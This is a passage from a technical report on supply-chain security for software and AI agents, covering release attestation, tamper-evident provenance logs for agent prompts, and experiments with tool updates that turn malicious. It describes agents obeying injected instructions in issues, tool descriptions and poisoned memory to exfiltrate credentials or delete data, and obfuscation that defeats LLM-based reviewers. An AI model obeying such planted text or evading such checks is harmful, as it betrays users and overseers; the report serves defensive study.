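A hosting platform may be unable to make any claim about code on an unprotected branch, so users who required source attestations would have had grounds to reject the Red Hat releases. The Source Track also suits skills, because a skill copied from a Git repository usually has no build step, and the useful evidence is who reviewed its text.

### Comparing a release with its source

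Users can compare a release with its repository even if the release has no attestation. The easiest check is whether the repository has a tag, a label on a specific commit, that matches the release number. An attacker who has only the registry password cannot create that tag. A missing file or package update can also be a warning, for example when a Python project that always publishes a source archive with its wheels omits the archive, or when a project updates only one of several packages that it normally releases together.

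The most thorough check is to compare the code itself. Mozilla.ai recommends downloading the package without its dependencies, unpacking it and comparing it with the tagged source. Comparing LiteLLM's packages with its repository would have exposed both malicious releases, including the one with malicious code hidden in an existing module.

Legitimate releases often fail these checks too. JavaScript projects commonly compile their code, merge many files into one and shorten the names in it, so the published code looks nothing like the repository. Build tools add version numbers and manifests, and many leave out the tests. Maintainers forget to tag a release, add the tag an hour later, or put the package's name before the version number in the tag because one repository holds several packages. Sometimes they build from a commit they never uploaded, a mistake that, according to SLSA, even Level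 1 provenance should catch.

To limit false alarms, users can compare each mismatch with those of earlier releases. A missing tag means little if the project has never used tags, but a new file that runs at start-up deserves attention in any project. This comparison takes time, and Mozilla.ai warns that such measures do not scale to hundreds of dependencies. Bloom estimates that AI agents on a developer's machine install close to 350 packages a month, not counting dependencies. An organisation would have to automate the tag and file checks and reserve the full comparison for packages that, like LiteLLM, handle credentials.

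### Rebuilding the release independently

A second party can check a compiled program by compiling its source again, since comparing the program with its source line by line is not useful. A build is reproducible if the same inputs always give bit-for-bit identical output. To make a build reproducible, developers have to remove everything that varies between runs, such as timestamps and the order in which tools process files. If two independent parties then build the same source and get different hashes, something interfered with one of the builds or its inputs.

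A signature cannot reveal such interference, because the build service signs whatever the build produces. The next table compares the checks for a project whose releases normally have attestations and are reproducible. It applies when the attacker has not created a false release tag and the published code is readable enough to compare.

| What the attacker did | Any valid attestation | Expected repository and branch | Comparison with tagged source | Independent rebuild from the tag |
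|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded a release with a stolen registry password and no attestation | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Published from a temporary branch | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Poisoned the cache of the genuine release build | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Got malicious code into the main branch | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The rebuilder has to start from the official tag, because starting from the commit in the attestation would reproduce malware from a temporary branch. Rebuilders must also be independent of one another, since one vulnerability in shared build software could compromise them all. Even independent rebuilders do not protect against a malicious dependency that they all download.

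The Go programming language comes close to this arrangement. Its module proxy builds packages from source in a way that others can repeat, and a public database of hashes ensures that all users get the same file. Where builds are not reproducible, a differing hash is not evidence of tampering, but users can still avoid a compromise confined to the original build system by installing the rebuilder's copy. Outsiders can rarely rebuild closed-source components, because the vendor would have to give them the code.

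### When the attacker controls the build

Malware can carry an attestation that is accurate in every field. In May 2026 attackers ran their own code inside the genuine release builds of TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, so the malicious packages came with attestations for the right builder, repository and workflow. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another compromised npm package with valid provenance that September. Valid attestations make such attacks worse because they give users a reason to trust the package.

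The SLSA project concedes much of this objection. It says that once hostile code runs in a trusted workflow, no policy applied to the attestation can undo the damage. It recommends combining provenance with other controls. Level 3 isolation would have blocked the poisoned cache that the TanStack attackers used. A policy can also require evidence of source review along with build provenance, but this would not have helped at TanStack, because the attackers did not change the reviewed source. Monitoring could have helped, because both workflow runs that published the malicious packages ended in failure. SLSA estimates that an alert on releases from failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes. A run can also fail after a legitimate release, for instance because a later step could not post the announcement, so the alert needs a quick check before anyone blocks the package.

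Isolating builds from one another is a convincing defense against poisoned caches, but Level 3 ensures only that a well-intentioned build runs securely. If the release build itself downloads a malicious dependency, isolation does not keep it out, because the dependency arrives as a normal input.

npm's staged publishing adds a human decision: a release waits until a maintainer approves it with a second authentication factor. BoostSecurity believes that this would have stopped the Red Hat attack. Registrations created since 3 September 2026 permit staged publishing by default, and maintainers choose whether to allow direct publishing as well. Approval works best against releases that the maintainer did not expect. If attackers alter a release that the maintainer has just started, the request looks normal, and only an inspection of the contents would reveal the change.

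### Model weights and bills of materials

Signing offers less protection for models than for packages. Users of a hosted model receive no file to check. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for signing downloadable models. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes, either through Sigstore or with the publisher's own key. NVIDIA began signing the models it publishes in its own catalogue the same year.

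A model signature does not show which data and training code produced the files. Rebuilding the model independently to find out is rarely practical, because repeating a large training run is very expensive and would not normally produce identical weights.

Under SLSA, a bill of materials is an inventory used to find known vulnerabilities and check licences, while provenance is evidence about the build. The two main formats for bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, added support for models and datasets in 2023 and 2024, though publishers still have to fill in the fields. An inventory will not expose a malicious component that nobody has reported. After a report, an organisation can use the inventory to find the agents that contain the affected version, provided that it lists exact versions and includes the skills and servers added since the build.

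## Logging where an agent's instructions came from

A bill of materials lists an agent's components but not the text they give the model during a run, and ordinary activity logs often omit that text too. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical developer who asks an agent to summarise recent GitHub issues. One issue contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them. It reads the developer's cloud credentials, sends them to an outside server and deletes the project's history. The logs contain only tool calls that look legitimate, because the agent had permission for all of them. A prompt provenance log would also show that a stranger's text had entered the model's context shortly before those calls.

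### The contents of an entry

The harness assembles the model's context before every call, so it is the obvious program to record what went in. Here is an entry for one call by a made-up agent that handles invoices, with the hashes shortened:

```json
{
  "entry": 212,
  "time": "2026-11-09T14:03:22Z",
  "run": "run-8841",
  "model": "example-model-2026-10",
  "system_prompt": { "version": "accounts-14", "hash": "9c41..." },
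  "tools_shown": [
    { "name": "find_invoice", "hash": "e07b..." },
    { "name": "send_file", "hash": "51d2..." }
  ],
  "context": [
    { "type": "user request", "hash": "06bd..." },
    { "type": "wiki page", "source": "supplier-list", "hash": "c3f8..." },
    { "type": "memory", "source": "run-8107", "hash": "77aa..." }
  ],
  "packages": "b19e...",
  "tool_call": { "name": "send_file", "to": "records.example", "file_hash": "4d60..." },
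  "approval": "rule 7: send_file allowed without asking",
  "previous_hash": "a85f..."
}
```

| Field | What it records | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| `entry`, `time`, `run` | The entry's place in the log and the task it belongs to | Puts the calls in order |
| `model` | The model identifier that the provider reported | Shows whether two runs used the same named version |
| `system_prompt` | The version and hash of the template | Shows whether the harness used an approved prompt |
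| `tools_shown` | A hash of each complete tool definition | Reveals a changed description or schema |
| `context` | The source and hash of everything else the model read | Leads back to the page, file or earlier run that supplied a text |
| `packages` | The hash of the lockfile in use | Identifies the package versions that the project specified |
| `tool_call` | The tool that the model requested, with its arguments | Shows where the model wanted to send the data |
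| `approval` | The rule or person that permitted the call | Shows whether anybody reviewed it |
| `previous_hash` | The hash of entry 211 | Helps to expose later changes to the log |

The log entry includes the definitions of tools that the model never called, because one tool's description can influence how the model uses another. The organisation also needs a store where it can look up each text by its hash. If the operator of a remote server changed a description for a week and then restored the old one, investigators with only the hashes could prove that the description had changed but could not read the altered version.

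When an instruction comes from an agent's memory, the log entry names the run that wrote the note. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, defines a stored item's provenance as the source, time and transformation that produced it. The transformation matters because agents often summarise what they store, and a summary can drop the detail that would have revealed its origin. Ding and colleagues warn that a poisoned note can take effect long after the attacker's session has ended. If the entry gave the source only as "memory", investigators would not know which earlier run to examine.

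Published formats don't cover all these fields. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system that records eight kinds of information about each action: the proposed action, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources in the context, the hashes of the agent's code and packages, and any delegation from another agent. The system leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because some providers' contracts may forbid logging it. Its list of context sources includes retrieved documents and earlier tool outputs but not the system prompt or tool descriptions, so an organisation that wants to detect altered components would have to add both.

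*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a logging format as an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone may submit to the IETF and that expires after six months. The format has an optional field for the version of a tool definition. MCP tool definitions carry no version number, so a hash would be more useful there.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing requests through software, divides a run into timed steps called spans. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, describes it as a useful building block but notes that few existing formats cover retrieval, tool calls, memory and outside effects together. An organisation that already uses OpenTelemetry could attach the hashes and sources to its spans instead of building a second system. It would still have to protect the log from changes.

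### How a hash chain exposes an altered entry

An intruder who can edit the log can remove the evidence of an attack. To make such edits visible, the logging program can link the entries in a hash chain, using the formula

```
h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)
```

Here e_i is the i-th entry, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and the two bars mean that the program joins the previous hash and the new entry before hashing them. Each hash therefore depends on all the entries before it.

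Suppose an intruder changes the address in entry 212 to that of the company's accountant. The hash of entry 212 changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 213. If the intruder corrects the stored hash, the hash of entry 213 changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 214. The intruder has to rewrite every later entry to remove the mismatch.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their system on an artificial log of 10,000 events. They tampered with it at ten positions, including the last two, and counted how often a verifier detected the tampering. The "Chain and batches" column below shows the results when the recorder also groups every 100 entries into a batch and computes one hash per batch. The last column shows the results when a public blockchain also holds a copy of the batch hashes.

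| Tampering | Hash chain only | Chain and batches | Chain, batches and outside copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An entry edited | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| An entry deleted | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Two entries swapped | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| A second version of the history | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain alone missed changes to the final entry because no later entry held its hash. This is a serious gap, since an intruder who has just done something will want to change that entry. The chain also failed when the log split at some point into two versions of the history. Each version is consistent, so a verifier who sees only one cannot detect the split.

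The check raised no false alarms, as expected from a comparison of hashes. The 100% results are less impressive than they look, because the simulated intruder left the later hashes unchanged, whereas a competent intruder would recompute them.

A chain protects only the fields that go into the hash. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026), another Internet-Draft, hashes seven fields for each action, including the tool's name, the time and the cost. It leaves out the inputs and outputs so that the logging program can shorten them later without breaking the chain. But someone could then replace the recorded address an agent sent a file to, and the log would still pass verification. *AIVS* also suggests storing the source of any JavaScript the agent runs, together with its hash, as proof of what ran. Both are part of the unprotected inputs, so an intruder could replace them together. A safer design would remove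 passwords from the inputs, hash the result and include that hash in the chain.

### Anchors and separate writers

An intruder who controls the program that writes the log can rebuild the whole chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder needed about 48 microseconds per entry, and at that speed an intruder could recompute 100,000 entries in about five seconds. Signing the entries doesn't help if the intruder can also use the signing key. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that an operator with access to both the database and the keys in their own system could rewrite the history and sign it again. Only somebody who held an earlier export could then prove that the log had changed.

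Outside anchoring preserves evidence of a log's earlier state by regularly sending the logging program's latest hash to a place where an intruder cannot change it. Anyone can later recompute the chain up to that point and compare the result with the saved hash. The anchor can be a signed timestamp from an independent authority, an entry in a public log like Sigstore's, or a record on a blockchain.

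Bindschaedler and colleagues chose a blockchain, which lets two companies settle a dispute without agreeing on a neutral party in advance. They concede that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits. An organisation checking its own agents for tampered components therefore has little reason to use a blockchain, provided that the agents cannot reach the storage.

The interval between anchors determines how much history an intruder can still rewrite. If an agent produces one entry per second and the recorder anchors every 100 entries, up to 100 seconds of the log are unprotected. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated that anchoring 100,000 entries at this interval would cost $2.30 on a network that runs on top of Ethereum and about $6,900 on Ethereum itself. Anchoring every ten entries would cut the gap to ten seconds and raise the cost on the first network to about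 $23. They measured the computing effort on a test network and assumed the currency prices.

Anchoring preserves only what the recorder wrote. Once an intruder takes over the machine, new entries may be false, and the recorder will anchor them anyway. Stone therefore recommends running the logging process separately from the agent, and Sharif suggests a gateway that records each request before passing it on. A gateway between the harness and the model's provider suits prompt provenance because it can record the system prompt and tool definitions exactly as the model receives them. It usually can't determine whether a paragraph came from a wiki page or from memory, so it depends on the harness to label the source, and a compromised harness could falsify those labels.

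No recorder can log an action that bypasses it. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that a missing event leaves no gap in the chain, because the chain links only events that reached the recorder. They suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove which program it is executing, but have not built this.

Few existing systems offer even the basic protection. Wang and colleagues call protection against later changes "the least developed attribute" in the works they reviewed. They judged the systems by their published descriptions, which did not mention signing or any other way to expose edits, so some systems may have protections that their developers didn't write about. They also chose the works by following citations from fifteen starting points, and no one independent checked their classification.

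### Tracing data sent to an unknown address

Suppose the company's firewall reports that at 14:03 on 9 November the invoice agent's machine sent data to records.example, an address nobody recognises. The model may have made a bad choice, somebody may have altered a tool description, or one of the agent's packages may be compromised.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, propose a general procedure for such cases. The investigator starts from the suspicious event, traces it back to its origin, traces its effects forward, and then checks whether the facts meet the definition of a particular kind of attack. For the invoice agent, the search could go as follows:

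1. The investigators search the logged tool calls for the address. Entry 212 contains it, so the model did request the transfer.
2. They search everything that the model had read by then, including the tool descriptions, for the same address. It appears in the description of `find_invoice`, in a sentence that tells the model to send a copy of every invoice there.
3. They compare the description's hash with the approved one. The two differ, and older entries show that the new description first appeared on 2 November.
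4. They repeat the model call in an isolated environment where `send_file` does nothing, several times with the altered description and several times with the approved one. The model requests the transfer only when it has read the altered description.

Without the last step, the investigators would know only that the model had read the sentence before it made the call. Wang and colleagues distinguish what a harness observes from what somebody infers afterwards and what the model declares about itself. A harness can observe that a description was in the context, but investigators have to infer that it caused the call. They can support that inference by changing one input at a time and running the step again. They should repeat each run, because the same input can produce different outputs. With a hosted model, this test is possible only if the provider still offers the same version. The model's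 own explanation is the weakest evidence, because a model may act on a text that it never mentions.

The second step might have found nothing. If the address appears in no text that the model read, and the model sometimes picks wrong recipients even with approved descriptions, a mistake by the model is the most likely explanation. Investigators should still read the approved texts, because a description may have been malicious from the start. An instruction can also direct the model to fetch the address from another source, and a search for the address will then lead to that source first.

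If the first step finds no matching call, investigators should suspect the code. A compromised package can send data without involving the model, even if every logged call is legitimate and every prompt was approved. Investigators cannot tell from the log alone that a package was responsible, because code inside a tool leaves no trace in the model's context.

| Question | Bad choice by the model | Altered tool description | Compromised package |
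|---|---|---|---|
| Does a logged call contain the address? | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Do the prompts and definitions match the approved ones? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does the model repeat the request with the approved description? | Sometimes | Rarely or never | There is no request to repeat |
| What evidence settles the cause? | The log and repeated runs | The log and repeated runs | The package's code and records of the machine's network activity |

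The log still narrows the search for a bad package. It shows which lockfile was in use at 14:03, so the investigators can compare the package versions in that file with public reports of malicious releases. If the model had asked to send the file to the accountant but the firewall had recorded records.example, the fault would lie in the code between the model and the network. This is a good reason to log the command that ran as well as the call the model requested, as Bindschaedler and colleagues do. A malicious tool can still hide what it does after receiving the command.

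### Tests on planted attacks

Li and colleagues tried their procedure on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5 as its model. Their system, Agent-BOM, turns the logs into a graph. One layer contains lasting components such as prompts, tools, skills and stored memories, and another contains the events of a run. Links between the layers show, for example, which decision selected which tool. To build the graph, they had to add recording code at the points where OpenClaw assembles the model's context.

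They staged four attacks that covered all ten categories of the OWASP list. In one, they installed a skill that claimed to look up the weather but also read local files, sent them off the machine and deleted local resources. They altered the agent's memory so that the agent would use the skill at the start of each session. The graph connected the skill to the request that triggered it, the command that ran it and the data that left the machine. In another attack, a user's message disguised a deletion command as a maintenance rule, which the agent saved to memory. A later session retrieved the rule and deleted the workspace. The investigators traced the deletion back through the memory entry to the original message.

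The memory case is more convincing because an ordinary log of the second session would not have contained the cause. In the weather case, the audit found the malicious behaviour by inspecting the skill's code, and the graph added the path from the code to the damage. Li and colleagues planted all four attacks themselves and reported no results from harmless runs, so their study gives neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate. They also assumed nobody could tamper with the logging.

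One rule for supply-chain attacks requires evidence that the agent loaded the untrusted component and selected it in one of its decisions. A package that steals keys during installation would not meet this condition, because the agent never selects it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how well structured fields help an investigator find the right log entry. In an artificial incident, they looked for the policy check on a destructive command. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a query on the structured field returned only the correct entry. When they checked whether another agent had delegated the action, the text search returned 13 matches, again with one correct. They wrote the queries themselves, and they compared their system with plain text files instead of an established logging product. Still, an investigator who has to read 79 entries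 to answer one question will be slow, and the agent may be running in the meantime.

None of these tests shows how complete a log is. Wang and colleagues found no agreed measure of completeness, which is hard to measure because a missing entry leaves nothing to count. They suggest running an agent in a test harness that records everything and checking how much of that record another logging system captures. None of the 25 sets of benchmarks they examined tests the whole path from sources through memory and tool calls to outside effects.

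### Live alerts and the search for affected runs

A program can check each new log entry against the list of approved hashes and raise an alert when an unapproved prompt or tool definition appears. The program doesn't need to interpret the text. This check can catch changes that a check at installation misses, such as an edit to an instruction file after the agent's software has copied it into place. It also covers machines where nobody set up pinning, as long as their requests pass through the same gateway.

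The gateway can stop unapproved text from reaching the model if it holds each request until the comparison is complete, but if it only logs the request, the alert may arrive after the agent has acted. Sharif's format requires the recorder to mark each entry as written before, during or after the action. The recorder must log a refusal before the action would have run, because a later entry cannot prove that the check took place in time.

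Legitimate updates will cause false alarms whenever a team starts using a new prompt before adding its hash to the list. If forty machines pick up the prompt, the program should send one alert for the new hash, not forty. Neither Bindschaedler and colleagues nor Li and colleagues measured how often such alerts would come from harmless updates. The rate will depend mostly on how reliably teams add hashes before using new prompts.

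The log also helps after someone else discovers a bad version. Suppose the operator of the invoice server announces that an intruder controlled the description of `find_invoice` from 2 to 9 November. The company can search its log for the hash of that description and list every run in which the model received it. The list should include runs that never called `find_invoice`, since the description was in their context too.

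For each of those runs, the investigators check what the agent did afterwards and which notes it wrote to memory. They then search for later runs that read those notes, and for any notes those runs wrote. Some of these later runs and notes may date from after 9 November, when the description was clean again. The company can then delete the affected notes and replace the credentials the agent could reach, instead of treating every run that month as suspect.

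This search is less reliable for packages. A package that runs code during installation can steal keys on a machine that never ran an agent, so the company also needs a list of the machines that installed it. The search also requires old entries, which Sharif recommends keeping for at least twelve months for high-risk systems and six months for others. If a compromise stays hidden for longer than that, the entries from its first weeks will be gone.

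### Signed prompts and inherited permissions

*Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) proposes using provenance to block harmful actions. In this design, every prompt carries a digital signature, a reference to the prompt the agent derived it from, and the user's original request. For example, when a user asks for an analysis of sales data, the agent may derive a second prompt that searches a particular file. A checkpoint in front of each tool verifies the signatures before the tool runs. A hash chain protects the conversation and the tool results in a similar way.

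Each prompt also carries a policy, with a set A of permitted resources and a set D of forbidden ones. A derived prompt gets its policy from its parent, the tool and the organisation:

```
A_child = A_parent ∩ A_tool ∩ A_org
D_child = D_parent ∪ D_tool ∪ D_org
```

The agent may use a resource only if all three policies permit it and none forbids it. Each new prompt can therefore remove permissions but not add them. If the user's original policy forbids credential files, an injected instruction may get the agent to search for files and list a folder, but the checkpoint will block it from opening the credentials. This holds however the attacker words the instruction, as long as the checkpoint works and the policy classifies the file as a credential file.

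The signatures are less useful for identifying a compromised component. The agent signs derived prompts with its own key, so if an altered description causes the model to send an invoice to a stranger, the resulting prompt will still have a valid signature. The policy will also permit the transfer unless it restricts `send_file` recipients. Rajagopalan and Rao say that their method does not prevent misuse of legitimate permissions, and they name writing good policies as its biggest limitation.

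They report that the system detected 100% of attacks in six categories, with no false positives and 1.8% overhead. It is hard to give these figures much weight because the paper doesn't include the number of attacks or harmless requests tested, and they promise the details for a later version. The paper also lacks the measurements behind the overhead, which they describe only as consistent with an earlier report on the platform of Rajagopalan's own company. For attacks that hide a harmful request in innocent wording, the design relies on a model that scores how far a prompt has drifted from the user's request. This scoring can miss attacks or flag harmless requests, and readers can't tell how often without the test set.

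### Storage, privacy and legal duties

Logging takes little time and storage. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' test, the full system took a median of 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes per entry, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain text logging. One entry in a hundred took up to about 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to close a batch and sign its hash, work it could do in the background. The test used artificial events, and a check on five recorded runs of a real coding agent covered only 38 events.

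If an agent's system prompt and tool definitions total 50 kilobytes and the agent makes 10,000 calls a day, logging their full text with each call would take 500 megabytes a day. Storing each version once and logging only its hash with each call reduces this to about 5 megabytes of log entries a day.

Wang and colleagues warn that agent logs can contain personal data, confidential documents and credentials, which makes the log a target for attackers. Sharif's format therefore forbids raw inputs and outputs and stores their hashes instead. An organisation that needs the originals has to keep them in a separate system with its own access controls.

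Hashing everything makes the log much less useful for investigations. The search for records.example worked because the entry contained the address in readable form. With a hash, the investigators could have confirmed an address they already suspected but could not have searched the descriptions for part of it. A reasonable compromise is to keep prompts, tool definitions and skills as readable text, since these rarely contain personal data, and to encrypt what users and customers supply. Destinations such as network addresses should also stay readable to investigators.

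Hashing also doesn't always hide a value, because someone can guess the input, hash the guess and compare the results. Sharif writes that a hash cannot be reversed, but this method doesn't require reversing it. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and a modern graphics card can hash all of them within seconds. For short or predictable values, the recorder should use encryption or a hash with a secret key.

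A person's right to have data erased conflicts with a log that nobody may change. Sharif solves this by replacing the deleted entry with a "tombstone" that keeps the original's hash, so that verifiers accept the break in the chain. An intruder could hide an incriminating entry by turning it into a tombstone, so verifiers should accept a tombstone only with a separate signature from whoever authorises deletions.

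Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid the break by storing the content encrypted, outside the chain. Each event has its own key, so an auditor can read three events out of a thousand without seeing the others. The recorder derives these keys from one key per batch, so anyone who obtains the batch key can read the whole batch. To erase one event permanently, the organisation has to destroy or replace that batch key as well. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether this would satisfy European data protection law.

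The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 does not prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering, and Stone writes that Article 19 sets no format for the logs. Sharif's draft still gives August 2026 as the starting date, but an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its use, so an agent that screens job applicants would normally qualify but a coding assistant usually would not.

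## Experiments on inspecting updates before they are adopted

Kan and colleagues tested how well automatic checks determine whether a new version of a component is safe to adopt, using tools that started out harmless and turned malicious in an update. Hash comparisons show that a component has changed, and provenance logs help investigators after something has gone wrong, but neither shows whether the new version is safe.

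### A working tool with a malicious update

The researchers wrote a small tool that tidies Markdown, a plain-text format, by removing stray spaces and repeated blank lines. They installed it in seven agent programs: Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, Claude Code, DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Pi and Goose. In the main experiment, all seven used the same language model, GLM-5.3-Flash. The researchers then replaced the tool with a version that still cleaned text but also did one of three other things:

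- It read a file of fake credentials and sent the contents to a test server.
- It placed an order through a test service.
- It overwrote a research note with text that the researchers had chosen.

Cleaning text requires none of these actions. All the traffic stayed on the researchers' own machine.

In the experiment's four conditions, the tool was malicious either from the start or only after an update, and the harm came either from its code or from its description, which asked the model to make an extra tool call. The researchers added an automatic reviewer, which agents don't include by default, to read each tool before installation. In this part of the study, it did not review updates.

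In each setting, the agent received 20 requests to clean a text, and the researchers repeated the round five times. An attack counted as successful only if evidence outside the agent confirmed it: the server had received the exact file, the order existed, or the note contained the chosen text. A task counted as complete if the agent's final reply contained the whole cleaned text. If the reviewer rejected a tool, the round scored zero for both the attack and the task. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

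| When the tool was malicious | Harm through its code | Harm through its description |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0% | 2.9% |
| After an update | 99.9% | 20.2% |

The reviewer blocked every tool that arrived with malicious code. The malicious updates succeeded because nothing examined them and the agents ran the new code with the old version's permissions. Some agents asked users to confirm each call, but a user who confirms a call approves the request without inspecting the code behind it.

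Malicious descriptions were less reliable because the model also had to follow them. Claude Code made the extra call in 297 of 300 tasks and OpenCode in none of 300, although both used the same model. The 20.2% figure also understates the damage. In the tests with the research note, the model overwrote the note in 42.4% of tasks, but only the 14.4% in which it used the chosen text were counted.

Kan and colleagues report that, overall, malicious code in updates had a 97.6% attack success rate and a 95.9% task completion rate. These figures match the averages over 42 settings, made up of the 21 combinations of agent and attack in the main experiment and 21 more in which other models ran the agents. In the main experiment alone, the attack succeeded in 2,098 of 2,100 tasks, and the agent delivered the cleaned text in 2,092.

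### Why a completed task is no sign of safety

A team testing an update usually checks whether the tool still works. These updates would have passed that check because each new version ran the original cleaning code and returned its normal result, even if the hidden operation failed.

Completing a task is evidence that an update is safe only if the agent fails more often with malicious updates than with harmless ones. In a later trial, the agent completed the task in all 30 runs with malicious updates and all 30 with harmless ones, so task completion did not distinguish between them.

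A failed task is not a sign that a hidden operation ran, either. Kan and colleagues also tested a tool that calculates statistics from a table. In 33 calls, the model passed it malformed input, and the tool stopped before calculating anything. The hidden operation came after that step, so it did not run, and the failed tasks were the harmless ones in these cases.

The same applies to a project's own test suite. It shows that the features work, but it would expose an attack like this only if someone also recorded which files the program opened and which servers it contacted.

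### Measuring how much a file has changed

Exact pinning holds back every update. A similarity hash allows a looser rule, because it gives similar files similar values. Kan and colleagues used a similarity hash called TLSH with this rule:

```
d = diff(TLSH(old file), TLSH(new file))
allow the update if d < t; block it if d ≥ t
```

The distance *d* is small when the files are similar, and the organisation sets the threshold *t* in advance. The researchers compared their three malicious updates with 40 legitimate ones, of which 20 were small edits and 20 added a feature such as caching or a new report format.

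| Threshold *t* | Malicious updates blocked | Legitimate updates blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 3 of 3 | 22 of 40 |
| 233 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 40 |

At a threshold of 145, the rule blocks every update that adds a feature. No other threshold separates the malicious updates from the new features either. The malicious updates had distances of 145, 156 and 233, and the new features had distances of 173 to 221, so any threshold that admits all the features also admits two of the attacks.

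These distances depend heavily on file size. The original tool was only 808 bytes long, and almost any addition changes a large part of such a short file. Real projects have longer files, and a threshold of 145 would have blocked only one of 18 past updates to two public MCP projects, from AWS and GitHub. But malicious additions to long files can also have small distances, because the distance measures how much changed and an attacker needs only a few lines to copy a credentials file. When the researchers planted a malicious addition in a file of GitHub's MCP server, the distance was 3. In another project, their malicious version had a distance of 9, compared with 22 for a legitimate update.

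### Review by a language model

A reviewer that reads the code can assess what an update does. Kan and colleagues also applied their automatic reviewer to updates. It combined part of Cisco's open-source MCP Scanner with GLM-5.3-Flash. For each update it returned "allow", "block" or "unknown", and an agent could run only the updates marked "allow". The reviewer rejected 59 of 60 malicious updates (98.3%) and allowed all 100 legitimate ones.

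The researchers then obfuscated the tools, rewriting the code so that it behaved the same but was hard to read. Companies do this to protect their code, so obfuscation alone does not indicate an attack. The reviewer now rejected only 4 of 60 malicious updates (6.7%), along with 7 of 100 legitimate ones. The attack succeeded in 85% of the planned tasks. In six rounds, the reviewer had already rejected the harmless first version of the tool.

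What a team can conclude from a rejection depends on how often malicious and legitimate updates each receive one. The likelihood ratio is the share of malicious updates that the reviewer rejects, divided by the share of legitimate updates that it rejects. To update the odds that a rejected update is malicious, multiply the earlier odds by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. For obfuscated code, the calculation is

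```
(4/60) / (7/100) = 0.067 / 0.070 ≈ 0.95
```

In the earlier example, an organisation has 10 malicious updates among 10,000, so each update has a 0.1% chance of being malicious before the review. After a rejection, the chance is 0.095%, so the team has learned almost nothing. The team also learns almost nothing when the reviewer does not reject an update, because the likelihood ratio is then (56/60) / (93/100), or about 1.004.

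A few different verdicts would have reversed the small drop below 1, so it does not show that rejected updates are safer. When the researchers submitted the obfuscated malicious code as a new tool, the reviewer rejected none of the 60 submissions.

For readable code, the likelihood ratio can't be calculated because the reviewer rejected none of the 100 legitimate updates, and the calculation would divide by zero. By the usual 95% standard, this result is compatible with a true rate of wrongful rejection of up to about 3%. At 3%, the likelihood ratio would be about 33, and a rejection would raise the chance that an update is malicious from 0.1% to about 3%. If the true rate were 0.1%, about half of all rejected updates would be malicious. An update that the reviewer did not reject would have about a 1 in 60,000 chance of being malicious.

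These estimates for readable code are optimistic. The 60 reviews covered only three malicious updates, each reviewed 20 times, so they are weak evidence of how the reviewer would handle others. The result also depends on how much of the file the reviewer receives. In a side test with readable code, it blocked 14 of 15 malicious tools when it read the whole source, but none when it read only a 2,000-character excerpt that left out the malicious part.

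Kan and colleagues also tried two scanners made for skills, SkillFortify and NVIDIA's SkillSpector.

| Scanner | Code | Malicious updates rejected | Legitimate updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillFortify | Readable | 3 of 3 | 20 of 20 |
| SkillFortify | Obfuscated | 0 of 3 | 0 of 20 |
| SkillSpector | Readable | 0 of 3 | 0 of 20 |
| SkillSpector | Obfuscated | 3 of 3 | 20 of 20 |

Neither scanner distinguished malicious updates from legitimate ones in any row. SkillFortify would have scored perfectly on a test that used only readable malicious code.

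SkillSpector rejected the obfuscated packages because it could not read their contents. Rejecting unreadable code is a defensible policy, since nobody has been able to review it. An organisation could adopt this policy if few of its suppliers obfuscate their code. From those suppliers, it would need the original source or a way to observe what the program does.

### Trial runs in a sandbox

Testers run an update in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to real data, and record the files it opens, the programs it starts and the servers it contacts. Obfuscating the code makes it hard to read but does not remove these actions.

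Kan and colleagues ran readable and obfuscated versions of their tools in a sandbox, with OpenCode as the agent. The monitor raised an alert in all 30 malicious runs and in none of the 30 harmless ones. With only 30 harmless runs, the actual false-positive rate could be as high as about 10%. The harmless runs were also easy to classify, because all used the original text cleaner, which has no reason to contact a server. A harmless tool that sends e-mail or synchronises files would be a harder test. The monitor would also miss behaviour that stays dormant during the test.

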